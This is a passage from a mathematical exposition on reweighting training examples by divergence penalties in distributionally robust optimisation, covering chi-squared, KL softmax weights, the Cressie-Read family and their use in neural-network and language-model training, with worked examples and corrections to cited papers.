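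If n ≥ 2ρM²/V, then λ ≥ M and the equality always holds. Duchi and Namkoong's theorem also gives a sample size beyond which the equality holds with high probability, but the printed sample size omits ρ. It cannot be sufficient for every ρ, because √(2ρV/n) grows without limit as ρ increases, while no weighted average of the losses can exceed the largest loss.

The ball penalises the standard deviation, while the penalty with fixed λ penalises the variance. In Duchi and Namkoong's ball, the implied λ grows like √n, where n is the sample size, so the weights approach equality and the cut-off eventually stops binding. With a fixed λ, the weights do not become more equal merely because n increases. A modeller who wants to keep protecting a subgroup as n grows therefore needs a fixed λ or a ball whose radius does not shrink.

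Economists had already used the same penalty. An investor who values a portfolio by its mean return minus a multiple of its variance can reject a payoff that is never lower, and sometimes higher, than the one they choose. This is the same problem as the incentive to do worse on easy examples, but with gains instead of losses. In 2009 Maccheroni and colleagues studied a corrected version, called monotone mean-variance preferences. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) writes it as a worst case over probability distributions with a penalty proportional to the average of r² − 1, which that literature calls the relative Gini concentration index. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* (2020) finds that the same index underlies an insurance premium equal to the expected claim plus θ/2 times the claim's variance,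 where θ corresponds to 1/λ.

The dual gives the corrected preference a simple form:

robust loss = min over τ of { τ + λ/2 + (1/(2λn)) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − τ)² }.

For a known τ, this is an ordinary average of a transformed loss. Similarly, *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) makes the point that investors in effect maximise an expected utility after committing in advance to the right level.

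### Scalings and conjugates

Papers use several quadratic generators for the same divergence. In the table, s is the scaled loss (ℓᵢ − η)/λ, where η is the threshold for that row's generator.

| Generator | Modulus κ | Conjugate φ∗(s) | Ratio | Robust loss if no weight is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(t − 1)² | 1 | s + s²/2 for s ≥ −1, otherwise −½ | max(0, 1 + s) | ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) |
| ½(t² − 1) | 1 | ½ + s²/2 for s ≥ 0, otherwise ½ | max(0, s) | ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) |
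| (t − 1)² | 2 | s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | max(0, 1 + s/2) | ℓ̄ + V/(4λ) |
| t² − 1 | 2 | 1 + s²/4 for s ≥ 0, otherwise 1 | max(0, s/2) | ℓ̄ + V/(4λ) |

The first two generators differ only by the free linear term t − 1, and the last two only by 2(t − 1). These terms shift the threshold but not the weights. For ½(t² − 1), the threshold equals the cut-off τ. Levy and colleagues switch to this form for their calculations, so their threshold is λ lower than the η used here.

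Duchi and Namkoong give the standard-deviation term as √(2ρV/n), while Ghosh and colleagues give it as √(ρV/n). Both are right, because Duchi and Namkoong use the generator ½(t − 1)² and Ghosh and colleagues use (t − 1)². A ball of a given radius for (t − 1)² is the ball of half that radius for ½(t − 1)².

As noted earlier, the table of Jin and colleagues mistakenly pairs ½(t − 1)² with the conjugate of (t − 1)². Code that used this pair would compute ratios of 1 + s/2 instead of 1 + s, as if λ were twice as large. For model A with λ = 1, the subgroup would receive 18.6% of the weight instead of 27.1%. The last row of the table, a general formula for a family of power divergences, gives the correct conjugate when its exponent is 2. Jin and colleagues use the mismatched conjugate again in an example where the robust objective's gradient noise is unbounded. That conclusion still holds, because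 it depends on the conjugate's quadratic growth and not on its coefficient.

### Pearson's and Neyman's chi-squared

Information theorists usually attach Karl Pearson's name to the generator (t − 1)² and Jerzy Neyman's to its adjoint, (t − 1)²/t. For weights q and reference p, the divergences are

Pearson: Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

Neyman: Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/qᵢ.

The penalty in this section is half of Pearson's chi-squared divergence. Operations researchers, including Ben-Tal and colleagues, often call this divergence "modified". The name makes sense in statistical testing, where Pearson's statistic divides by the frequencies expected under a hypothesis and Neyman's modified statistic divides by the observed ones. In robust optimisation the observed frequencies are the reference p, so Pearson's divergence, which divides by p, corresponds to Neyman's statistic.

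Confusing Pearson's chi-squared with Neyman's would change the results far more than a factor of ½ would, because Neyman's version (the reversed chi-squared in the earlier tables) never gives an example zero weight and so has no cut-off.

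## The Kullback-Leibler penalty: exponential weights

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, like Neyman's chi-squared, leaves every example with positive weight. Its generator φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 has slope log t, so an extra unit of loss multiplies an example's weight by a fixed factor, whereas under the chi-squared penalty ½(t − 1)² it adds a fixed amount to the weight.

### The weights and the closed form

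The stationarity condition ℓᵢ − η = λ log rᵢ gives

rᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

The ratios must average to one, and because η only scales all of them by the same factor, the equation has an explicit solution:

η = λ log( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓⱼ/λ) ), and qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

The weights are the softmax of the scaled losses. In the dual, the conjugate eˢ − 1 averages to zero at this threshold, which leaves only η. The threshold and the robust loss are therefore the same number:

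**robust loss = λ log( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ).**

Write q̂ for the softmax weights, so that ℓᵢ = η + λ log(n q̂ᵢ). Substituting this into the objective for any other weights q gives

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ) = η − λ KL(q‖q̂).

KL divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so q̂ is the only maximiser. The identity also implies that any other weights fall short of the maximum by exactly λ times their divergence from q̂.

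For model A with λ = 1, the exponentials average 1.734 and the robust loss is 0.550. Each subgroup example has a ratio of 4.26, so the subgroup receives 42.6% of the weight, compared with 27.1% under chi-squared. Model B has a lower robust loss, 0.321, so robust training again selects model B.

The ratio of two weights is exp((ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)/λ), whatever the other losses are. A gap of 0.69λ doubles the weight, and a gap of 3λ multiplies it by about 20. The robust loss can also be computed easily from groups of the data. Applying the formula to the groups' robust losses, with each exponential weighted by the group's share of the data, gives the robust loss of the whole data set.

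Code should subtract the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials, and add it back to the result. The weights do not change, and no exponential can then overflow.

### Exponential tilting and entropic risk

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. It multiplies each probability by exp(aℓᵢ), here with a = 1/λ, and rescales the results to sum to one. The function K(a) = log((1/n) Σ exp(aℓᵢ)) is the cumulant generating function of the losses. Its first and second derivatives are the mean and variance of the loss under the tilted weights, so stronger tilting raises this mean unless the losses are all equal.

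The robust loss is K(a)/a. Expanding it for large λ gives

robust loss = ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) + M₃/(6λ²) + …,

where M₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. For model A with λ = 1, the first three terms are 0.290, 0.162 and 0.082, and they add up to 0.535, close to the exact 0.550. The first two terms are the chi-squared robust loss when its cut-off does not bind. The KL penalty therefore also responds to skewness, which is large for model A because a few examples have very high losses. For a normally distributed loss, every term after the second is zero.

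In finance, the same formula is called the entropic risk measure. If a person's dissatisfaction with a loss L is exp(L/λ), the robust loss is the certain loss that they would find as bad as the uncertain one. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, uses this name, but its η is 1/λ, so a larger η means stronger reweighting.

The entropic risk also appears inside the dual for a KL ball. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, study models whose deployment changes the data they later encounter. For a ball of radius ρ, they write the worst expected loss as the infimum over λ of

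λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ.

In the toy example, the data point z is normal with standard deviation σ, and the loss is θz. The best λ is σ|θ|/√(2ρ), and the worst-case expected loss exceeds the ordinary expected loss by σ|θ|√(2ρ). This λ is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, so halving θ also halves λ.

### Why a modulus of 1/n is less alarming than it looks

The generator's second derivative is φ″(t) = 1/t, so its strong convexity modulus κ is 1/n on [0, n], where n is the number of training examples, and zero over all positive numbers.

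On a finite sample of n examples, κ = 1/n, so the penalty's modulus λnκ equals λ. The weights therefore have Lipschitz constant 1/λ, regardless of n.

This bound can be loose, as the earlier comparison of models A and B showed, and differentiating the softmax explains why. A small rise ε in ℓᵢ raises qᵢ by qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ε/λ and lowers every other weight qⱼ by qᵢqⱼε/λ. For small changes in the losses, the Euclidean change in the weights is at most qmax/λ times the change in the losses, where qmax is the largest current weight. At equal weights this is 1/(λn), the same sensitivity as under chi-squared. For model A with λ = 1, qmax is 0.043, so the weights are about 23 times less sensitive than the general bound allows and about 12 times less than under Nair's sharp constant of 1/(2λ).

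The proportional change in each weight is also bounded. If no loss changes by more than δ, a softmax weight's numerator and denominator each change by a factor of at most exp(δ/λ), so the weight changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/λ). This bound is useful in a large data set, where every weight is tiny and an absolute bound may exceed the weight itself.

**Pinsker's inequality** explains the stability without using the ratios at all. It states that

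KL(q‖p) ≥ ½ (Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|)².

To prove it, we merge the examples into two groups, one with the examples whose weight is higher under q than under p and one with the rest. By Jensen's inequality, merging cannot increase the KL divergence. Let the first group's total weight be x under q and y under p. As a function of x, the two-group divergence has zero value and zero slope at x = y, and its second derivative is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is at least 4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(x − y)². The first group gains exactly the weight that the second loses, so the absolute changes in weight sum to 2(x − y), and the divergence is at least half the square of this sum.

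KL(q‖p) is the height of the function Σ qᵢ log qᵢ above its tangent plane at p. Pinsker's inequality says that this height is at least half the squared ℓ1 distance between q and p, where the ℓ1 distance is Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The function is therefore strongly convex with modulus 1 in the ℓ1 norm, and the KL penalty has modulus λ, as the earlier curvature calculation showed.

The ℓ1 result is stronger than the Euclidean one with the same modulus. If 100 weights all change by the same absolute amount, the ℓ1 distance is ten times the Euclidean distance, so its square is 100 times larger. The Euclidean modulus does not reflect how much larger the KL penalty is for a change spread over many examples.

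The identity for the objective and Pinsker's inequality also bound the error from approximate computation. If weights achieve an objective within ε of the maximum, they differ from the softmax weights by at most √(2ε/λ) in ℓ1 norm. These arguments do not depend on n, so they also hold for an infinite population whenever the robust loss is finite.

### When the population is unbounded

The robust loss over a whole population is λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and this expectation may be infinite. If the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the robust loss is −λ log(1 − 1/λ) for λ > 1 (1.39 at λ = 2) and infinite for λ ≤ 1. A log-normal loss has a finite mean and variance, but its robust loss is infinite for every λ.

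The problem is not visible in a training set, because an average over finitely many examples is always finite. Keeping only the largest term of the sum shows that the sample's robust loss is at least ℓmax − λ log n. With exponential losses of mean 1 and λ = 0.5, this lower bound is typically about 4.0 for 1,000 examples and 7.5 for a million. The computed value keeps growing with the data set because the population value is infinite.

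The conjugate eˢ − 1 has the same problem. Its second derivative, eˢ, is unbounded, so the conjugate is not smooth on the whole line. With η fixed, raising an example's scaled loss by 0.01 increases a ratio of 1,000 by about 10. The softmax is more stable because it recomputes η, so a rise in one exponential also raises the denominator.

If the loss is bounded, the robust loss is finite but can still be hard to estimate. Suppose the loss is 10 with probability 1 in 22,000 and zero otherwise. At λ = 1, the robust loss is about 0.69, and it comes entirely from the rare event. About 4% of samples of size 1,000 contain the event, and the robust loss computed from any other sample is zero.

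*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences* (Li, 2026) analyzes this more generally, for divergence balls and losses between −B and B. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, as it does for KL, the number of samples needed for a given precision has a bound that holds for every population. But for KL the ratio grows only like log t, and Li's lower bound on the sample size contains the inverse of this growth, which is exponential. For B = 1 and a radius of 0.1, Li's theorem implies that any estimator based on 20,000 samples has an error of at least 0.005 at least a quarter of the time for some population. For an error of 0.0025, the number of samples rises to about six million, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes only four times as many samples.

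### Hardness weighted sampling

Fidon and colleagues turned the softmax formula into hardness weighted sampling, a training method for deep networks. The method stores one loss per training example. Before each step, it multiplies the stored losses by β = 1/λ, applies softmax, and draws a batch of examples with the resulting probabilities. It then computes the current losses on the batch, replaces the stored ones with them, and takes a gradient step.

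Because hard examples already appear more often in the batch, the plain average of the batch's gradients estimates the robust gradient. With a uniformly sampled batch, we would need to multiply each gradient by n qᵢ. The extra computation is one softmax over n stored numbers, since the network computes the batch losses anyway.

The stored losses are out of date, so the sampling probabilities are slightly wrong. Fidon and colleagues correct for this with an importance weight on each drawn example,

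exp((current loss − stored loss)/λ),

which they clip to a fixed range. If an example's loss has risen by λ since its last use, its gradient counts 2.7 times as much. Clipping prevents a single large change from dominating the step, at the price of some bias.

The importance weight also leaves out the change in the softmax denominator. If every loss has fallen by λ since it was stored, the correct weights are unchanged, but the formula multiplies every gradient by 0.37. The correction therefore acts partly as a smaller step size while the losses are falling quickly.

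Under KL, every example has a nonzero chance of being drawn, but that chance can be too small to matter. For model A at λ = 0.1, the method would draw a given majority example about once in 1.8 billion draws, so the example's stored loss would practically never change. Prospect, the algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, avoids this by choosing uniformly at random which stored loss to update. It also stores a gradient for each example to reduce noise, which takes far too much memory for a large network.

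The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Fidon and colleagues kept only 1% of the training images of the digit 3 and left the test set unchanged. With β = 10, hardness weighted sampling improved accuracy on the 3s by more than 15 percentage points over ordinary training. The test favours the method because the rare class had clean labels and the test set contained many more 3s than the training set.

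The second experiment trained a 3D U-Net, a standard segmentation network, to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with an expert's. Hardness weighted sampling reduced the interquartile range of the Dice scores by 2% for two of the tumour regions, the enhancing tumour and the tumour core. The reduction is small. It also doesn't show whether the method helped the worst cases, as robust training is meant to, because the interquartile range describes only the middle half of the patients.

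The 2022 journal version added fetal brain segmentation, where the method made a state-of-the-art system more robust to variations in anatomy. For brain tumour segmentation, it reported better robustness to differences in imaging protocol. These comparisons are early evidence that reweighting improves on ordinary training, but they do not isolate the effect of the KL generator.

### Exponential weights in language-model training

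Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the same weights to language models, usually with a softmax over the current batch, which understates the robust loss when the batch is small. With λ = 1 and random batches of ten, model A's robust loss averages 0.494 across batches, compared with 0.550 on the full data set. Its plain average loss is 0.290. About 35% of these batches contain no subgroup examples, so reweighting within them cannot help the subgroup.

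*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* enlarges the effective batch by collecting the losses from all the processors before computing the weights. It subtracts the mean loss of this global batch from each loss and divides by the temperature, which corresponds to λ. Subtracting the mean has no effect if the weights are then normalised over the whole batch. If each processor instead subtracted its own mean without a joint normalisation, an average example on a processor with hard data would get the same weight as one on a processor with easy data. The paper also keeps the temperature above 0.000001 for numerical stability. This prevents division by zero, but near that limit a loss only 0.001 above the mean would have an exponent of about 1,000, and the exponential would overflow unless the code also subtracts the largest loss.

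*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* reweights spans of tokens in the model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses a KL ball of fixed radius, so it finds a new λ for each batch by minimising the one-variable dual.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* proposes Warden, which combines a KL ball with a fixed KL penalty. The temperature in Warden's exponential weights is the ball's multiplier plus the penalty strength. It therefore never falls below the penalty strength, and even a large ball cannot put all the weight on the worst example. Warden adjusts the multiplier for each batch, and a variant without this adjustment performed substantially worse. This may be because the range of losses changes as the model improves, so a fixed λ reweights the examples by different amounts at different stages.

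KL penalties can also apply to whole groups of data. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) continued the pre-training of the language model Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, changing only the rule for weighting data domains to one that includes a KL penalty. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary and measures average accuracy across tasks, which does not show whether the worst domain improved.

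Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the worst case of the DPO loss over a KL ball and proves that the result is strongly convex in the model's parameters. The strong convexity comes from the DPO loss, not from the modulus κ. For each fixed set of weights, the loss is strongly convex provided the weighted data are varied enough, and taking the maximum over the weights preserves this. The generator matters only because it determines the ball, which must not contain weights so concentrated that the weighted data are no longer varied enough.

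**The sign of the exponent** separates these methods from others that look similar. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO whose objective, in the present notation, is

−λ log( (1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/λ) ).

This is the minimum over q of the weighted loss plus λ times the KL divergence, so it uses the most favourable reweighting. The loss on a pair is −log ν, where ν is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. The pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/λ). With λ = 1, a pair with ν = 0.9 gets nine times the weight of a pair with ν = 0.1. Worst-case weights would instead give the pair with ν = 0.1 nine times the weight of the other.

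Dr.DPO aims instead to reduce the influence of pairs that conflict with the model's current ranking and may be mislabelled. But a pair from a rare group with unusual preferences can look the same as a mislabelled one, so the method would reduce its weight too. The change of sign also removes the guarantee of convexity, because a minimum of convex functions need not be convex.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) likewise gives more weight to examples with low scores, but its scores come from an optimal transport problem instead of the training losses. Its KL penalty allows any reference distribution, and the exponential solution is unique if every example has a positive reference weight.

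## The Cressie-Read family and which members meet the conditions

The chi-squared and KL generators belong to the Cressie-Read family, which is indexed by a real number k called the order. It also contains reversed KL, the squared Hellinger divergence and Neyman's chi-squared. Cressie and Read proposed the family in 1984 for categorical data. One formula covers all these divergences, so a single calculation shows which are strongly convex and on what interval, and which can give an example zero weight.

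### One formula for five divergences

For any k other than 0 and 1, the generator of order k is

φₖ(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Its derivatives are

φₖ′(t) = (t^(k − 1) − 1)/(k − 1) and φₖ″(t) = t^(k − 2).

For every k, φₖ(1) = φₖ′(1) = 0 and φₖ″(1) = 1, so the whole family is already on the common scale.

At k = 0 and k = 1 the formula for φₖ is zero divided by zero, so we define φₖ by its limit. We can identify both limits from the slope. As k approaches 1, φₖ′(t) approaches log t, the slope of the KL generator. At k = 0 the slope is 1 − 1/t, the slope of the reversed KL generator −log t + t − 1. The other named members follow by substitution. Setting k = 2 gives ½(t − 1)², half of Pearson's chi-squared, k = ½ gives 2(√t − 1)², and k = −1 gives (t − 1)²/(2t), half of Neyman's chi-squared.

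The adjoint of φₖ is the generator of order 1 − k. Swapping the arguments of the divergence therefore exchanges order 2 with order −1 and order 1 with order 0, and leaves order ½ unchanged.

This pairing makes the two limits easy to confuse. In their 2011 discussion paper, Ben-Tal and colleagues list KL as order 1 in a table of special cases, but a footnote to another table gives KL as order 0 and Burg entropy, their name for reversed KL, as order 1. The footnote has the limits the wrong way round, as the slopes show. Kuhn and colleagues give the correct limits, as does Melo. A modeller who followed the footnote and chose order 0 would expect exponential weights but get weights that grow without bound as a loss approaches a finite value.

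Names and scales also vary within this family. *Minimum divergence estimators, Maximum Likelihood and the generalized bootstrap* (2020) uses the name "modified" chi-squared for order −1, while Ben-Tal and colleagues use it for order 2. The 2020 paper also gives the Hellinger divergence a coefficient of ½, although the family's formula gives 2. Melbourne indexes the same family by α = 2k − 1, so KL has α = 1 and reversed KL has α = −1.

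### What the second derivative settles

On any interval, the best modulus is the infimum of t^(k − 2). Three cases cover every order.

**Order 2** has a strong convexity modulus of 1 over all t > 0. No other order k has a positive modulus over that range, because the second derivative, t^(k − 2), tends to zero as t grows if k < 2 and as t approaches zero if k > 2.

For **orders below 2**, the second derivative falls as t grows, so its smallest value on (0, n] is n^(k − 2). Every such generator is strongly convex on a finite sample, but its modulus shrinks as the sample grows. The penalty on the weights has modulus λnκ = λn^(k − 1), so the weights have Lipschitz constant n^(1 − k)/λ. For 100 examples and λ = 1, this constant is 0.1 at order 1.5, 1 for KL, 10 for Hellinger, 100 for reversed KL and 10,000 for Neyman's chi-squared.

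For orders below 1, the growth with n reflects how sensitive the weights actually are to the losses, not just a loose bound. Take reversed KL with 100 examples and λ = 1, and suppose two examples share the highest loss and the other 98 losses are 100 lower. The top two each have about 49.5% of the weight. Raising one of their losses by 0.001 and lowering the other by 0.001 moves about 2.5 percentage points of weight between them. Under KL, the same change moves only 0.05 percentage points.

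For **orders above 2**, the second derivative approaches zero as t falls to zero, so the modulus on (0, n] is zero for every n. With two examples, the penalty on the weights is still strongly convex, because at least one ratio is 1 or more, where the curvature is at least 1, and any transfer of weight changes that ratio. With three or more examples, one example can hold nearly all the weight while two others have tiny ratios. Moving weight between those two barely changes the penalty, so strong convexity fails for the weights too.

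The generators of every order are strictly convex, so the worst-case weights are unique and the robust loss is differentiable even above order 2, where only the Lipschitz bound fails.

Which members satisfy published assumptions also depends on the interval. Jin and colleagues require the conjugate to be smooth, which is equivalent to the generator being strongly convex on the whole half-line. Their table of motivating examples lists KL and the Cressie-Read generators for every real k, but of these only the generator of order 2 meets the assumption.

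Read literally, the definition of Fidon and colleagues also allows only order 2. Two continuous derivatives on [0, n] require k ≥ 2, because the second derivative, t^(k − 2), is infinite at zero for smaller k. Strong convexity on the same interval rules out k > 2. If differentiability were required only for t > 0, every order up to 2 would qualify.

### A cut-off above order 1, a ceiling below it

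Setting φₖ′(r) equal to the scaled loss s = (ℓ − η)/λ gives the ratio

r = (1 + (k − 1)s)^(1/(k − 1)).

If k > 1, the ratio is zero when s ≤ −1/(k − 1). If k < 1, the ratio becomes infinite at s = 1/(1 − k).

Both limits correspond to the same number, b = η − λ/(k − 1). In terms of b, the formula is

r = ((k − 1)(ℓ − b)/λ)^(1/(k − 1)).

When k > 1, b is a cut-off below the threshold η, and the ratio is a power of the loss's excess over b. When k < 1, b is a ceiling above η, and every loss must stay under it. As k approaches 1 from either side, b moves infinitely far from η, so KL, the k = 1 case, has neither a cut-off nor a ceiling.

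*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) derives the formula for k > 1 and makes the same change of variable from η to b. One line of its proof says that the best ratio is zero whenever s < 0. The condition should be s < −1/(k − 1), but the final conjugate is correct.

### Orders above 1

The cut-off moves closer to the threshold η as k rises, from 2λ below it at order 1.5 to λ below at order 2 and λ/2 below at order 3. The slope of the curve where it reaches zero also depends on k. The slope is 1/φₖ″(r) = r^(2 − k), which at the cut-off is zero for orders between 1 and 2, one at order 2 and infinite above order 2.

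At order 1.5, for example, r = (1 + s/2)² above the cut-off. An example's weight falls smoothly to zero as its loss falls, without the corner that the chi-squared curve has at its cut-off. Orders between 1 and 2 can therefore give some examples zero weight while keeping the weights smooth functions of the losses.

At order 3, r = √(1 + 2s), and small ratios are very sensitive to changes in the losses. With λ = 1 and three examples, two with equal losses and the third with a loss 4.44 higher, the ratios are about 0.01, 0.01 and 2.98. Raising the first loss by 0.0001 and lowering the second by the same amount changes their ratios to about 0.02 and 0, so each ratio moves 100 times as far as its loss. If the two ratios had started at 0.001, the factor would have been 1,000. It grows without bound as the starting ratios approach 0, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

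A weaker bound, called Hölder continuity, takes its place. For k ≥ 2, any two ratios x and y satisfy

(φₖ′(x) − φₖ′(y))(x − y) ≥ |x − y|^k/(k − 1).

We can use this in the earlier proof of the Lipschitz bound, where strong convexity gave κ(x − y)² on the right. Write k∗ = k/(k − 1). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz to other powers, then gives

(Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ′|^k)^(1/k) ≤ [ ((k − 1)/λ) · (Σ |ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ′|^(k∗))^(1/k∗) ]^(1/(k − 1)).

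At order 2 this is the earlier Lipschitz bound. At order 3 the right side contains a square root, so a change in the losses that is 10,000 times smaller gives a bound only 100 times smaller. The weights are still continuous, but stale or noisy losses can disturb them much more than a Lipschitz bound would allow.

A large λ restores strong convexity where it matters. If the losses span a range B, the lowest scaled loss is at least −B/λ. When λ > (k − 1)B, no ratio can therefore fall below

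(1 − (k − 1)B/λ)^(1/(k − 1)).

At order 3 with λ = 4B, this lower limit and the modulus on the ratios that can occur are both 0.71. But no example then comes near zero weight, so a modeller who wants the penalty to discard easy examples cannot use this remedy.

**Balls and heavy tails.** The order also determines how strongly extreme losses affect the result. For a divergence ball of radius ρ and k > 1, Melo gives the worst weighted loss as

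min over b of { b + (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · [(1/n) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − b)^(k∗)]^(1/k∗) }.

The ball limits the average of rᵢ^k to 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, which is where the factor in front of the square bracket comes from. Hölder's inequality then shows that no weights in the ball can give a weighted average loss above this expression, whatever the value of b. As k grows, the exponent k∗ falls towards 1 and the largest losses matter less. If ρ grows with k so that the factor stays at 1/α, the limit is CVaR.

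For an unbounded population, the robust loss under a penalty is finite when the loss has a finite moment of order k∗. This order is 3 for k = 1.5, 2 for k = 2 (a finite variance) and 1.5 for k = 3. A log-normal loss has a finite robust loss for every k > 1, but an infinite one under KL for every λ. Li's bounds on the necessary sample size also depend on k∗.

### Reversed KL, Hellinger and Neyman weights

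Below order 1 every example keeps some weight, because φₖ′(0) is minus infinity. The three named members have these weights:

| Divergence | Order | Ratio at scaled loss s | Ceiling on the losses | Ratio at s = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | ½ | 1/(1 − s/2)² | η + 2λ | 0.028 |
| Reversed KL | 0 | 1/(1 − s) | η + λ | 0.091 |
| Neyman's chi-squared | −1 | 1/√(1 − 2s) | η + λ/2 | 0.218 |

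Under reversed KL, an example's weight is inversely proportional to how far its loss is below the ceiling.

Low losses keep far more weight than under KL, where the ratio at s = −10 is 0.000045. High losses gain weight very quickly. The slope of the curve is r^(2 − k), so at r = 10 it is 32 for Hellinger, 100 for reversed KL and 1,000 for Neyman's chi-squared, compared with 10 for KL.

The ceiling exists because the penalty grows only linearly for large ratios, as with squared Hellinger. As t grows, φₖ(t)/t approaches 1/(1 − k), a limit that Kuhn and colleagues list for orders between 0 and 1. In a finite sample, η rises with the largest loss and keeps that loss below the ceiling. If the population's losses are unbounded, no threshold is high enough, and the robust loss is infinite for every λ.

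The same limit weakens the control that a bounded range of losses gives. If the losses span a range B, the counterpart for k < 1 of KL's bound exp(B/λ) is

r ≤ (1 − (1 − k)B/λ)^(−1/(1 − k)),

and it applies only if λ > (1 − k)B. Under reversed KL with λ = 2B, no ratio exceeds 2. With λ = B or less, n is the only limit that holds for every sample size.

When code updates η and the model's parameters together, a parameter update can push a loss above the ceiling, where the dual expression is infinite and the formulas in the table no longer apply. For reversed KL, a scaled loss of 1.1 gives a ratio of −10. Neyman's formula takes the square root of a negative number. Hellinger's formula is the most dangerous because its result looks normal, such as a ratio of 4 for a scaled loss of 3. Code should therefore keep η above ℓmax − λ/(1 − k), where ℓmax is the largest loss in the whole training set,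 not only in the current batch.

Published conjugates do not always show where this limit lies. The general formula is

φₖ∗(s) = (1/k)[(1 + (k − 1)s)^(k∗) − 1].

Ben-Tal and colleagues restrict the conjugate formula to s < 1/(1 − k), which is right for orders below 1. Above order 1, the formula holds for s > 1/(1 − k), and the conjugate is −1/k below that point. Jin and colleagues and Melo replace the inner bracket with zero when it is negative. This is correct above order 1 and also between 0 and 1, where it gives infinity. For negative orders it gives −1/k, although the conjugate is infinite. Code that differentiated this version for Neyman's chi-squared would give zero weight to every example above the ceiling, and those examples have the highest losses.

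Scaling can also hide the differences. In the tables of Ben-Tal et al. and of Melo, the conjugates of all three divergences in the table above are finite only up to s = 1. But those tables use (√t − 1)² as the Hellinger generator and (t − 1)²/t as the Neyman generator, whose second derivatives at t = 1 are ½ and 2. When all three generators are rescaled to have second derivative 1 there, the limit is 2 for Hellinger and ½ for Neyman, and remains 1 for the third divergence.

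### Two symmetric divergences outside the family

The Jensen-Shannon and Vincze-Le Cam divergences compare each of two distributions with their average. Melbourne obtains Jensen-Shannon by applying KL to both comparisons, and Vincze-Le Cam, up to a constant, by applying Pearson's chi-squared. Scaled so that φ″(1) = 1, the generators and ratios are:

- **Jensen-Shannon:** φ(t) = 2t log t − 2(t + 1) log((t + 1)/2), with r = e^(s/2)/(2 − e^(s/2)).
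- **Vincze-Le Cam:** φ(t) = (t − 1)²/(t + 1), with r = 2/√(1 − s) − 1 for s > −3 and zero below.

Jensen-Shannon has a loss ceiling at η + 1.39λ, and Vincze-Le Cam has one at η + λ. Jensen-Shannon has an infinite slope at zero weight, so it never gives an example zero weight. Vincze-Le Cam has a slope of −3 at zero weight, so it gives an example zero weight when the example's loss is 3λ or more below the threshold η.

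The second derivative of the Vincze-Le Cam generator, 8/(t + 1)³, approaches zero for large t, so chi-squared loses its strong convexity on the half-line when it is made symmetric, as Melbourne notes. On a finite sample, however, the generator satisfies even the literal definition of Fidon and colleagues, because it is twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex on [0, n].

Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, uses a representation that explains why positive moduli on the half-line are so rare. A wide class of generators consists of weighted averages of the functions

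½(t − 1)²/(ρt + 1 − ρ), for ρ between 0 and 1.

Here ρ indexes the divergences and is not the radius of a ball. On the common scale, Pearson's chi-squared has ρ = 0, Vincze-Le Cam has ρ = ½ and Neyman's chi-squared has ρ = 1. KL is a weighted average of the divergences over ρ from 0 to 1, with density 2(1 − ρ). The class of such averages also includes Jensen-Shannon and the Cressie-Read divergences of orders −1 to 2.

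The second derivative of each component is 1/(1 + ρ(t − 1))³. This is always 1 when ρ = 0, and otherwise approaches zero as t grows. A generator in this class therefore has a positive modulus on the half-line only if its average gives positive weight to the single point ρ = 0, and the modulus equals that weight. KL's average gives no weight to any single point, so its modulus is zero. On (0, n], every component has a second derivative of at least 1/n³, so Neyman's chi-squared has the smallest modulus in the class and Pearson's has the largest.

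The representation also suggests a way to combine properties that no Cressie-Read member has together. Take

φ(t) = (1 − ε)(t log t − t + 1) + (ε/2)(t − 1)²

for a small positive ε. Its modulus is ε on the whole half-line, and its slope at zero is still minus infinity, so no example loses all its weight. The ratio solves (1 − ε) log r + ε(r − 1) = s, which has no elementary solution but is easy to find numerically. With ε = 0.1, a scaled loss of 3 gives a ratio of about 10.1, compared with 20.1 under KL. The slope of the curve never exceeds 1/ε.

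### The conditions for each divergence

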